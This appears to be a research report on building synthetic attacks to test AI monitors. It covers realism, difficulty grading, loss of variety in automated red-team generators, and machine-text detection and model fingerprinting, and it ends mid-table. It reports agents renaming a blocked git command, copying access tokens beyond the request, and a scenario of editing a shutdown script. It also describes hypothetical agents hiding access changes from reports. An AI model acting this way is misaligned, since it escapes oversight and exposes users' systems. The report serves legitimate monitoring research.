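A low realism score does not prove that a generator's attacks are too obvious, because some judges mistake real harmful conversations for tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this more than Gemini 3 Pro. In Kissane and colleagues' comparison, Sonnet 4.5 ranked real conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations between the harmful ones and ordinary coding sessions for realism. When given only the opening messages of real harmful conversations, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 remarked, without being asked, that they might be in a test in about 1% of their responses.

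People sometimes ask for harmful things in plain words, and some genuine attacks will be crude. Obviousness is an artifact only to the extent that synthetic attacks are more obvious than genuine ones. A red team that removed every blunt request and every obvious theft would create the opposite artifact, a test set with no crude attacks.

Kissane and colleagues' shutdown scenario probably contains both components. In the original version, an agent with administrator rights receives an alert that a newer model will replace it and that all its progress will be lost, and happens to be able to edit the shutdown script. Audits built from this had a realism win rate near 0%, even with real system prompts and code. A rewritten version placed the same temptation inside a longer research project, and the win rate rose to 15.0%. Real prompts and code then added only 4 points. The rewritten version still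 tested whether the agent would interfere with its own shutdown, so part of the original problem was how the auditor presented the harm. The win rate could still be below 50% because of other flaws in the simulation, or because a real conflict over a shutdown would also seem suspicious. Separating these two explanations would require transcripts of real agents in such a conflict.

### What developers have found in real use

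Misbehaviour that developers reported from real use in 2026 often differs in purpose from a typical synthetic attack. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* collects three examples from the developers' documentation. Moonshot AI described its model Kimi K3 as excessively proactive and prone to unexpected decisions when it met small problems or unclear instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on the version-control program git by giving the command another name. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had asked only that the job keep running.

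In each case the model was trying to finish the user's task and went beyond what it was authorized to do. Red teams more often write attacks in which the agent secretly pursues a separate goal. In the storage example, an agent like those these developers describe might give the outside account access to the folder because a test kept failing without it, and then mention the change in its report. A monitor that looks for concealment could miss this. The consequences can still be serious, since copied access tokens can expose a whole system.

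These cases don't show how difficult real attacks are in general. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs by running monitors over internal traffic, so their cases exclude anything the monitors missed. The continuation audits, in which simulated users extended real coding sessions towards this kind of overreach, give some idea of severity. About seven in ten scored 1 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the three models' averages were between 1.38 and 1.53. If real overreach is similar, a test set containing only serious harm would miss most of the range of severity.

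### Deliberate and accidental bugs

Software engineers have faced the same problem for longer. Evaluating a bug-finding tool requires many known bugs, and real ones are hard to collect, so researchers insert artificial ones. There are enough real bugs to compare with artificial ones directly, which is not yet true of attacks. The results apply to attacks only by analogy, because attacks, unlike most bugs, are deliberate, but they show how making a flaw on purpose changes how hard it is to find.

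*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) ran eight fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs until it crashes, on 20 targets for about 733,000 hours of processor time. The fuzzers found many inserted bugs but none of the 50 publicly reported vulnerabilities in the same collection. One reason was that the inserted bugs tended to be in code that ordinary inputs already reach. Another was that the insertion tool made many of them crash the program only when part of the input matched a fixed number, and that number could be read in the program itself. With a list of these numbers, one fuzzer found 655 of 861 bugs, compared with 15 without it.

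*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studied a detector trained on inserted bugs in which a program uses the wrong variable. The detector was nearly perfect on new inserted bugs. When real bugs from public code replaced them, recall (the equivalent of a monitor's catch rate) fell by 56% and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell by 7%. Precision dropped to 3% when the test also included correct code in realistic proportions. Some of the loss in recall may reflect shortcuts that the detector learned in training, so it isn't a pure measure of difficulty.

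The comparison closest to a monitor's task is in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), where twelve language models reviewed code that describes computer hardware. The bugs were either natural mistakes that a language model had made while writing the code or single changes inserted into a correct version, such as a swapped operator. Both kinds of bug were tested on the same 42 designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%), and ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than inserted ones. The catch rates of 94% and 98% are close, but the reviewers missed natural bugs about three times as often. They wrongly rejected correct code at similar rates in the two conditions (22% and 21%).

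*RTLReviewBench* also shows why developers still need graders. Before it checked the simulations that decided which code was faulty, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one generator. Errors in those labels had made that generator's bugs look like a weakness of the models. Strict filters can make a test too easy, but wrong labels can have the opposite effect.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a much larger gap when it evaluated five models as code reviewers. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.847 on synthetic bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The synthetic changes had a median of five lines and contained one familiar error each. But scores also fell about fifteenfold on large changes, so the size of the real changes may account for much of the gap.

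Sonwane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 work as a coding agent on real software projects and compared the bugs it made on purpose with those it made by accident. They told it either to insert a subtle bug or to add a new feature, which sometimes broke something else. Models then tried to fix these bugs and others from earlier collections. The figures below all come from the same agent software.

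| Collection | Origin of the bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 fixed | GPT-5 fixed | GPT-4o fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real reports from users | 66.9% | 65.7% | 29.3% |
| R2E-Gym | Human edits, reversed | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| SWE-Smith | Deliberate, by rules and models | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| BugInstruct | Deliberate, by the agent | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| FeatAdd | Accidental, by the agent | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

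The accidental bugs were harder than the agent's deliberate ones for two of the three models, but for GPT-4o the deliberate ones were harder. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also fixed fewer of the deliberate bugs than of the human ones, probably because the agent was told to write bugs that a careful reader could not reliably find. A red team that asks for subtle attacks can therefore get ones that are too hard.

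The accidental bugs also came with much larger changes, averaging about 4,400 tokens, compared with 435 for the deliberate ones. This size difference alone might make them harder to fix. Fixing a bug from a written report is also a different task from noticing one, so these percentages don't measure how often a monitor would catch the bugs.

### Grading attacks by difficulty

Generators can make attacks too easy or too hard, so it helps to measure difficulty and report results for each level separately. They can also produce a range of levels. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of bugs inserted into machine-learning code from 1 to 5, where 1 is open sabotage with invented comments to justify it and 5 resembles an honest mistake.

 

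*Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) describes a generator that targets the weaknesses of learned bug detectors. The detectors' miss rate was up to 40.53% higher on this generator's bugs than on those of two other generators. Realism and difficulty are separate properties, since a bug that looks like an honest mistake can be easy to find, and obvious sabotage can be missed if it is in code that nobody checks.

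Developers can grade attacks by difficulty using a reference monitor, which should be a different model from the monitor they want to test. Otherwise the hardest level would by definition consist of attacks that the tested monitor misses. The reference monitor scores every attack several times, along with a large set of harmless sessions. An attack might count as easy if its average score is above that of 99% of the harmless sessions, moderate if it is above that of 90%, and hard otherwise. The developers then have the generator write more attacks for any level with too few, and report the tested monitor's catch rate at each level.

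Bundt and colleagues similarly defined a bug's difficulty as the median time fuzzers needed to find it. The choice of fuzzer matters, since one inserted bug took one fuzzer about 100 seconds, another more than two hours and a third about three days. Using several reference monitors would show whether an attack is hard in general or only for one of them.

The same bug shows why difficulty should be measured rather than inferred from the red team's intentions. The bug was supposed to be hard because three input values had to satisfy an equation together, but several fuzzers set two of the values to 0 or 1, which left a simple comparison. Artifacts can mislead a reference monitor in a similar way. If the monitor flags a subtle attack because of a phrase left over from the generator's instructions, the attack will end up in the easy level.

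A more basic objection is that nobody knows how difficult genuine attacks will be, so nobody knows which level matters. Testing at several levels at least puts bounds on the monitor's catch rate. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 95% of obvious attacks, 80% of moderate ones and 30% of subtle ones. If genuine attacks were 10% obvious, 30% moderate and 60% subtle, it would catch 51.5% of them. Any other mix of these levels would also give a rate between 30% and 95%. That range is wide, but it shows the uncertainty that the single figure of 82.3% from the filtered test set leaves out.

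The bound holds only under two conditions: genuine attacks are no harder than the hardest level in the test, and the monitor does as well on genuine attacks as on synthetic ones at each level. Other artifacts could violate the second condition. Developers can make the first more plausible by having the policy model attack as subtly as it can, although this works only if the model uses its full ability. They can also grade the few known incidents on the same scale, although these may be easier to catch than most. The catch rate at the hardest level, 30% in the example, is the most that developers can safely claim without evidence that genuine attacks will be easier than that level.

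## Attacks that resemble one another too closely

A large set of synthetic attacks may contain only a few distinct ones. Suppose the red team asks its generator 300 times for a harmful change to the storage configuration and gets 100 versions each of three ideas. A monitor that catches one version of an idea will probably catch most of the others. The standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attacks per idea and ρ is the correlation between results for the same idea. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 attacks give about as much information as six independent ones. The repetition also makes a batch easier to recognize as synthetic than a single transcript, and a monitor trained on the set may learn to catch the three ideas and little else.

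Mode collapse is a generator's tendency to produce a few kinds of output again and again. It can affect an attack's goal, method or wording. In the storage example, the goal is to expose customer records, the method is to slip a new rule in among forty sensible edits and leave it out of the report, and the wording is the text of the code, comments and messages. A generator can vary one of these while repeating the others.

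### Why generators repeat themselves

Some of the repetition comes from the way developers train chat models. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind. Training usually maximizes a reward r that stands for these preferences, minus a penalty with weight β for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, p_ref. The ideal result gives each text x a probability

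p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for generators that developers train to write attacks. Under this formula, a mild preference can greatly change how often a model writes one kind of attack. If the earlier model wrote a tidy, conventional kind of attack 20% of the time, and raters prefer that kind by 0.3 when β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its share rises to 83%, even if no rater dislikes variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) cites Kirk and colleagues (2023) as evidence that preference training reduces the diversity of a model's outputs.

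Reusing one prompt makes this worse, because every call draws from the same narrow distribution. A generator that gives half its probability to one idea will return that idea about 150 times in 300 calls. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared generators fine-tuned with and without prompts that named a particular kind of harm and style of attack. Those with the specific prompts filled 70% to 74% of a grid of harm and style combinations, and the others filled 57% to 61%.

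Reinforcement learning can narrow the output much further. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, write the usual objective as the maximum expected reward

max over θ of E[R(x)], with x drawn from π_θ,

where π_θ is the generator's distribution over attacks and R(x) is the reward for attack x, such as a classifier's score for how harmful the target's response is. This expectation is an average of the rewards, weighted by how often the generator produces each attack. It cannot exceed the highest reward, and it reaches that value only if the generator never produces anything less than the best. If there is a single best attack, the optimal generator writes that attack every time.

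The table shows the ideal shares of three attacks under different objectives, assuming that the earlier model produced all three equally often.

| Attack | Reward | Reward alone | Penalty, β = 0.01 | Penalty, β = 0.1 | Proportional to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 100% | 87.6% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| B | 0.88 | 0% | 11.9% | 33.8% | 33.5% |
| C | 0.85 | 0% | 0.6% | 25.0% | 32.3% |

Attack C is almost as good as attack A, but a generator that maximizes reward alone never writes it.

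When several attacks tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, so the objective doesn't favour variety. Training tends to settle on whatever succeeds first. Tava's generator wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The training method weights each attack by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If one attack in 16 succeeds, its weight is nearly 4, while each failure gets about −0.26. The update makes the successful attack and others like it more likely, so the next group contains more of them. Once all 16 succeed, every weight is 0, and the reward no longer pushes the generator towards different attacks.

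### Three measures of variety

Suppose a set contains three attacks, which a reviewer summarizes as follows:

- A: gave an outside account read access
- B: gave an outside account write access
- C: turned off logging for one folder

One measure is n-gram overlap, the share of an example's n-word sequences (n-grams) that also occur in the other examples. A and B each contain five two-word sequences and share three of them, while C shares none with either. The overlaps are 60% for A, 60% for B and 0% for C, for an average of 40%. Self-BLEU, a common version of this measure, combines sequences of several lengths. A lower value means more varied wording.

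Another measure is average embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If texts A and B score 0.9, A and C 0.4, and B and C 0.5, the average over the three pairs is 0.6. Researchers often report 1 minus this average, here 0.4, as the diversity.

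Measuring coverage requires a grid. One such grid has three harms as rows (widening access, switching off monitoring, deleting data) and two ways of reporting the change as columns (leaving it out, mentioning it). If the agent left all three changes out of its report, A and B fall into the same cell and C into another, so the set covers two of six cells, or 33%.

The measures can disagree. Suppose the generator adds D, "let someone external view the files". Average overlap falls from 40% to 30% because D shares no two-word sequence with the others, but coverage stays at 33% because D does much the same thing as A. Coverage, in turn, ignores how often the generator uses each cell. A set with 95 attacks in one cell and one in each of the other five has a coverage of 100%, but its entropy, which measures how evenly the attacks are spread, is only 0.16 on a scale from 0 (all in one cell) to 1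 (perfectly even).

### How variety shrinks during training

Researchers have mostly studied collapse in generators of single prompts that try to make a chatbot respond harmfully. All but one of the experiments below are of this kind, and the exception studies instructions hidden in web pages and tool results. None studies transcripts in which an agent misbehaves. The objective would have the same optimum for those transcripts, but the effect could differ in size.

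Tava trained three generators purely for success, alternating with training the chatbot they attacked. After each of 24 updates, each generator wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. The main measure of spread was the average embedding distance between attacks for the same request, as a fraction of the untrained generator's. Because the compared attacks share a goal, this measure captures only differences in method and wording. At the final checks, the three generators retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the original spread. Their first-try success rates had risen from between 0% and 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

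In two of the runs, the spread rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling, so a short pilot would have made training appear to increase variety. Other measures also showed narrowing by the end. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. One of seven families of method accounted for none of the untrained generators' 20 successes but 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates. At the last update, its share was 79%, 63% and 32% in the three runs.

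Part of the measured decline comes from length. In two runs the attacks roughly doubled in length, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures were 71%, 68% and 72%, so about 30% is a safer estimate of the loss than nearly 40%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which can exaggerate an effect.

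### Rewarding difference and changing the objective

The simplest remedy is to reward the generator for variety. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first used a language model to produce many different goals, each with its own success criterion. They then trained a generator to make several attempts at each goal, with a reward for differing from its most similar earlier attempt. One version of the reward counted only differences in style. It removed the directions that the goals accounted for from the embeddings and compared what was left.

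The table shows their results against GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity columns give the average embedding distance, and the results for each trained method are averaged over three runs.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Added reward for novelty across batches | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
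| Separate goals and criteria | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, with a reward for differing from past attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, counting only style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Beutel and colleagues recovered more than half of the untrained generator's diversity with a moderate drop in success rate. But a varied list of goals helps only if the generator has to pursue them, and these generators often ignored theirs. Only 3% of attacks from the two versions with repeated attempts met the criterion for the assigned goal, compared with 15% from the version with separate goals alone. The reward also included a general score for harmful content, which was easier to earn. In a second experiment, on instructions hidden in web pages and tool results, the criterion was the only measure of success, and the trained generators met it 32% to 42% of the time.

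A different approach is to change what counts as optimal. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, aim to produce each attack in proportion to its reward, as in the last column of the earlier table. This requires π(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. Nobody can calculate Z, so the usual method learns an estimate during training, and a bad estimate can push the generator into a narrow region. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing attacks in pairs. Their loss for two attacks is

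[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

Z cancels out because it is the same for both attacks. For attacks A and C in the earlier table, the loss is zero when the generator writes A about 1.06 times as often as C.

Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each generator and grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a 92% success rate, but its successes fell into only 3 groups, or roughly 313 per group. A standard GFlowNet had a 94% success rate and found about 18 groups, while their modified GFlowNet had a 93% success rate and found 134.

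The pairwise loss explains only part of this gain, and the choice of fluency rule mattered more. The classifier that supplied the reward gave nonsense text a moderate score, and without a fluency rule both the standard and the pairwise objective ended up producing gibberish and found no successful attacks. With a conventional penalty for departing from a reference model, the standard objective found 14 successful attacks and the pairwise objective found 20. Replacing that penalty with a rule that rejects only texts whose least likely words are too improbable raised the counts to 67 and 108.

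### Making the generator leave familiar ground

Yun and colleagues found that a set of attack prompts can have high embedding diversity even when most of the prompts have similar goals. A standard GFlowNet and a generator with a novelty reward both varied the wording of their prompts far more than the goals. The prompts were fairly far apart by embedding distance, but most fell into the same category of harm.

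To make attacks more varied, Active Attacks periodically trains the target chatbot to refuse the attacks found so far, which removes the reward for repeating them. It then resets the generator to its starting state and restarts the search. After five rounds, it combines the attacks from every round. Its printed examples for one target cover 6 of 11 categories of harm, while those from each earlier method all fall into a single category.

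Active Attacks also tested each set of attacks against a chatbot trained to refuse the other. Averaged over four target models, 28% of the Active Attacks prompts succeeded against chatbots trained on the GFlowNet's prompts, but only 0.24% of the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded in the reverse test. This is good evidence that the new set contains kinds of attack that the old one lacks. The extra training took about 6% more time. Not all of the new set's variety is useful, though. One of the six printed examples is an ordinary medical question that the classifier had labelled as harmful, so a generator trained to avoid familiar attacks may also start to produce harmless prompts that the classifier mislabels.

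Tava's chatbot also learned to refuse successful attacks, but the generators' attacks still became less varied. One possible reason is that Tava never reset the generators. Another is that the chatbot's training was light, since the success rate against it kept rising. Tava didn't test the generators against an unchanging chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot's training slowed or sped up the loss of variety.

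Wang and colleagues define the kinds of attack they want in advance, using a grid of 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of attack (154 cells). They divide the styles among four generators and ask for an attack from a particular cell. The reward is the attack's harm score multiplied by the probability, as estimated by judge models, that the attack belongs in that cell. They store the best past attacks for each cell separately, so that one successful kind cannot displace the others.

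Against three target models, this method covered 96% to 98% of the grid. A GFlowNet covered 74% to 80%, and ordinary reinforcement learning covered 58% to 68%. The original benchmark prompts covered only 11% to 13%, so a collection can be narrow before anyone trains a generator on it.

These coverage figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the same judges supplied both the reward and the measurement. When a different model relabelled the styles, the sum of the best harm scores across the grid fell by 2% to 10%, but was still the highest of the three methods. A filled cell can also contain a weak attack. The reported totals imply an average harm score of 0.62 to 0.86 per filled cell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

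### A varied set can still look synthetic

None of these experiments compared its attacks with genuine ones, and variety alone does not make a synthetic set more like them. Suppose that 80% of genuine attacks in the storage example widen access and mention it in the report. A generator that spreads its attacks equally over the six cells of the toy grid puts 17% of them in that cell, so the total variation distance between its attacks and the genuine ones is at least 0.63. If a collapsed generator wrote only attacks that widen access and mention it, the distance on the same grid would be 0.20.

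Broad coverage of goals and methods is still useful, because a monitor should also catch rare kinds of attack. As with levels of difficulty, developers can report a catch rate for each combination of goal and method, and weight the rates by how often they expect each combination in real use.

Wording needs a different standard, because genuine attacks by a single policy model would share that model's habits and might well resemble one another in style. A set in which every attack reads as if a different person had written it would then be too varied. As a rough benchmark, developers can measure how much the wording varies across the policy model's harmless sessions and aim for similar variation in the attacks.

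Forcing attacks to differ can also leave marks. Beutel and colleagues found that a generator could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, and they introduced a length penalty to prevent this. A reward for difference can also make a set too even. If a red team produces exactly ten attacks in each of the six cells, a reader of the whole batch has reason to be suspicious, because 60 independent attacks would divide that evenly less than once in 10,000 sets, even if all six kinds were equally common. Choosing each attack's cell at random, with the intended frequencies, avoids this pattern.

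## What detectors of machine-written text can and cannot show

Detectors of machine-written text estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. They cannot separate model-written synthetic attacks from the policy model's genuine attacks, because both are machine-written. A perfect detector would give both the same label, even if the synthetic attacks came from a different company's model.

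Detection can still expose attacks that people wrote. In the storage example, a red team member might type the new access rule and rewrite the closing report by hand, leaving human text where a real session would contain only the policy model's. Detection can also expose simulated users. People write most requests in real sessions, but the auditor writes them in an automated audit, so a machine-written request is evidence of a test, though weak evidence because real users also paste in text that a model wrote or polished.

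In the remaining cases, the question is which model wrote the text, a problem researchers call attribution. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) treats attribution as related to detection but not equivalent to it, and the evidence on the two is quite different.

### How detectors work

Likelihood-based tests rely on the fact that models tend to write text that other language models find easy to predict. The simplest score is the average log probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word):

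s(x) = (1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here n is the number of tokens in the passage x, and p is the probability that a scoring model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Predictable text scores higher, and the detector flags any passage whose score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the agent's closing report contains the sentence "Merged duplicate rules and verified that all tests pass." The probabilities below are invented.

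| Token | Merged | duplicate | rules | and | verified | that | all | tests | pass | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Log | −9.21 | −6.21 | −3.91 | −1.61 | −5.30 | −1.20 | −1.90 | −3.00 | −0.92 | −0.51 |

The logs add up to −33.77, so the score is −3.38.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) measured this score on human passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews and on machine-written passages, using the old model GPT-2 for scoring. Among ten-token passages, human ones averaged −5.48 with a standard deviation of 1.37, and machine ones averaged −5.35 with a standard deviation of 1.15. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 5% of human passages is −5.48 + 1.645 × 1.37 = −3.23, so the detector would not flag the sentence. About 6% of human passages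 and 4% of machine passages would score at least as high as the sentence, so its score is almost no evidence either way.

Other likelihood tests are meant to correct for subjects that are predictable whoever writes about them. Binoculars compares how well two related models predict the passage. Fast-DetectGPT compares each word with the alternatives a model might have chosen at the same point.

Supervised classifiers instead learn from passages labelled as human or machine. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple one, which counts short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech and feeds the counts to a standard decision-tree method. The classifier's F1 scores on four public data sets were between 0.95 and 0.99. Other classifiers are language models trained further on labelled passages.

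Style representations are embeddings in which texts by the same author end up close together. A detector can then attribute a new text to the author whose samples are nearest. *AgenTag* (2026) does this for pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a description. It can learn to recognize a new coding agent from a few labelled examples without retraining the underlying model, which an ordinary classifier cannot do.

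### How often detectors are wrong

Good detectors raise few false alarms on ordinary prose written before chatbots. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay AI-written. Also counting "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

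Agreement between two detectors with unrelated errors is much stronger evidence of machine-written text than a flag from one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied an open version of Pangram and a version of Binoculars to 1.77 million web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages (0.3%), about as many as one would expect if their errors were unrelated.

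Editing makes detector results harder to interpret. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors flagged 9% to 15% of recent academic texts, although vendors advertise false positive rates below 1%. Some of the writers may have used AI, so some of these flags may be correct. When a model had only polished human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. When software had rewritten machine text to pass as human, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of the texts.

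Human editing can also change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found this with 13 detectors and more than 135,000 pairs of academic manuscripts and their professionally edited versions. According to Janga and Zhan, the detectors' false positive rates in that study ranged from 0% to 100%. A single accuracy figure for "AI detectors" therefore means very little.

Detection depends heavily on passage length. The table shows the share of machine-written passages that two detectors caught in Janga and Zhan's test. Each length had its own threshold, chosen to flag 5% of human passages.

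| Tokens | Average log probability | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% |

They estimate that the simpler score would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. The passages came from two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, so the figures could differ for other models.

A threshold chosen for long passages can also fail on short ones, because an average over few tokens varies more. When Janga and Zhan used the 200-token Binoculars threshold on ten-token human passages, it flagged 29% of them. Short human passages get lower values on the simpler score, so its long-passage threshold flagged only 1% of them but also caught much less machine text.

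The false positive rate also depends on the kind of text. At 50 tokens, a single threshold for the simpler score flagged 13.2% of human-written passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news. A developer trying to detect simulated users would therefore have to set the threshold using real requests to coding agents, which are shorter and less formal than Wikipedia or news text.

Paraphrasing can make machine text harder to detect, and it can make human text look machine-made. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) ran text by a DeepSeek model through a standard paraphrasing tool, and the three best commercial detectors still caught 81% to 84% of it. A mode meant to make the text sound human reduced this to between 52% and 71%. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), paraphrasing raised the share of human documents that Binoculars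 flagged from 1% to 14%, and for another detector the share reached 20%. Such flags are partly correct if a machine did the paraphrasing. A red team could therefore hide the human origin of its attacks by having a model rewrite them, but the rewriting would leave that model's own patterns in the text.

Supervised detectors also perform worse on text from models that were absent from their training data. McGovern and colleagues' classifier did about as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, but it caught far less of the text written by a new model. Developers replace their models every few months, so these detectors need regular retraining.

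### Detecting machine-written code

Detectors do worse on code, which makes up much of what a coding agent writes. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected about two million code samples in nine programming languages, each written by people or by one of 77 models. They trained detectors on solutions to algorithm puzzles in three of the languages and tested them on other languages and other kinds of code.

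| Test code | Average F1 of the detectors |
|---|---|
| Familiar kind, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Familiar kind, new language | 0.42 |
| New kind, familiar language | 0.20 |
| New kind, new language | 0.21 |

Over the whole test, no trained detector beat random guessing, which scored 0.46. The detectors had learned features of puzzle solutions, such as standard opening lines, that had little to do with authorship in research code or ordinary software. Every detector misclassified some of the same human-written samples, but at least one detector correctly identified each machine-written sample.

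Detectors were also less reliable on code of mixed origin. When a model had rewritten or completed human code, the best of Orel and colleagues' detectors labelled 58% of the results as entirely machine-written. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on the same problem. The entry scored 0.69 at sorting code into human, machine, hybrid and deliberately disguised, and it also did worst on the hybrids. Neither test included hybrids of the reverse kind, where a person inserts an attack into code that the policy model wrote.

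A detector is therefore unlikely to recognize a two-line access rule in a configuration file as human-written. Simulated users produce more text, but this helps only if the detector can combine their messages. A request like "tidy up the storage permissions and check nothing breaks" has about ten tokens, the length at which Binoculars caught 10.5% of machine passages. Twenty such requests would total about 200 tokens, the length at which it caught 59%, though Janga and Zhan tested continuous passages, not collections of short messages.

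### Telling one model from another

Identifying which model wrote a text is much easier than these results might suggest, at least for prose from a known list of models. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same 11,000 prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the responses, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the choice was between only two models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

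A classifier's accuracy also limits how similar two sources can be. If it reaches accuracy a on equal numbers of texts from each, the total variation distance D between them is at least 2a − 1. For the pair that was hardest to tell apart, D was therefore at least about 0.94. That figure is for ordinary answers to ordinary questions, and two models' attacks could be closer together or further apart.

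A fingerprint is a stable statistical pattern that identifies a model in this way. To find out which features of the text carry the fingerprint, Sun and colleagues altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What remained of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words replaced by a marker | 73.1% |
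| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify which model wrote most responses. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often opened with phrases like "based on the text". But favourite words can't be the only difference, because responses could still be identified after paraphrasing and translation. The summaries suggest that the models also differed in what they mentioned. In a test with four smaller models, asking for plain text lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

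Some of the style that classifiers detect comes from training data. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models (models without chat training) on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. When they trained two copies of one base model on responses from two different chat models, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Generators that have learned from one another's output may therefore share a style.

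Models trained on identical data can still produce distinguishable text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. When three models differed only in size, a classifier identified the source of 55.6% of texts, compared with 33.3% by chance. When they differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the order of the data, accuracy was 46.1%. When only the initial weights differed, it was 39.9%.

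These fingerprints are real but faint, since the classifiers were wrong about half the time even after training on a million texts per model. A monitor that reads one transcript could hardly use them. The experiment does show that a developer cannot count on a separately trained model to write exactly like the policy model, even when both are trained with the same recipe.

### Related models and fewer cues

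Red teams might more realistically use a close relative of the policy model as the generator. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) tested how well fingerprints distinguish such relatives. The researchers collected answers to 799 prompts and trained simple classifiers on four kinds of features: layout and length, grammar and vocabulary statistics, exact word and character sequences, and embeddings that mainly represent meaning.

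The combined features were 81% accurate at identifying which of eight models wrote a response, compared with 12.5% by chance. The models came from eight different families and included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Removing the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation reduced accuracy to 67%, or to 56% if another model had first paraphrased the whole response. Layout and length were the most fragile features. Used alone, their accuracy fell from 52% to 26% after the same removal, while the accuracy of word and character sequences fell only from 80% to 68%.

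The next table compares pairs of related models. The stripped versions are paraphrases without those visible cues. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout, and the bounds on D follow from the accuracies by the same rule as before.

| Pair | Original text | Bound on D | Stripped paraphrase | Bound on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
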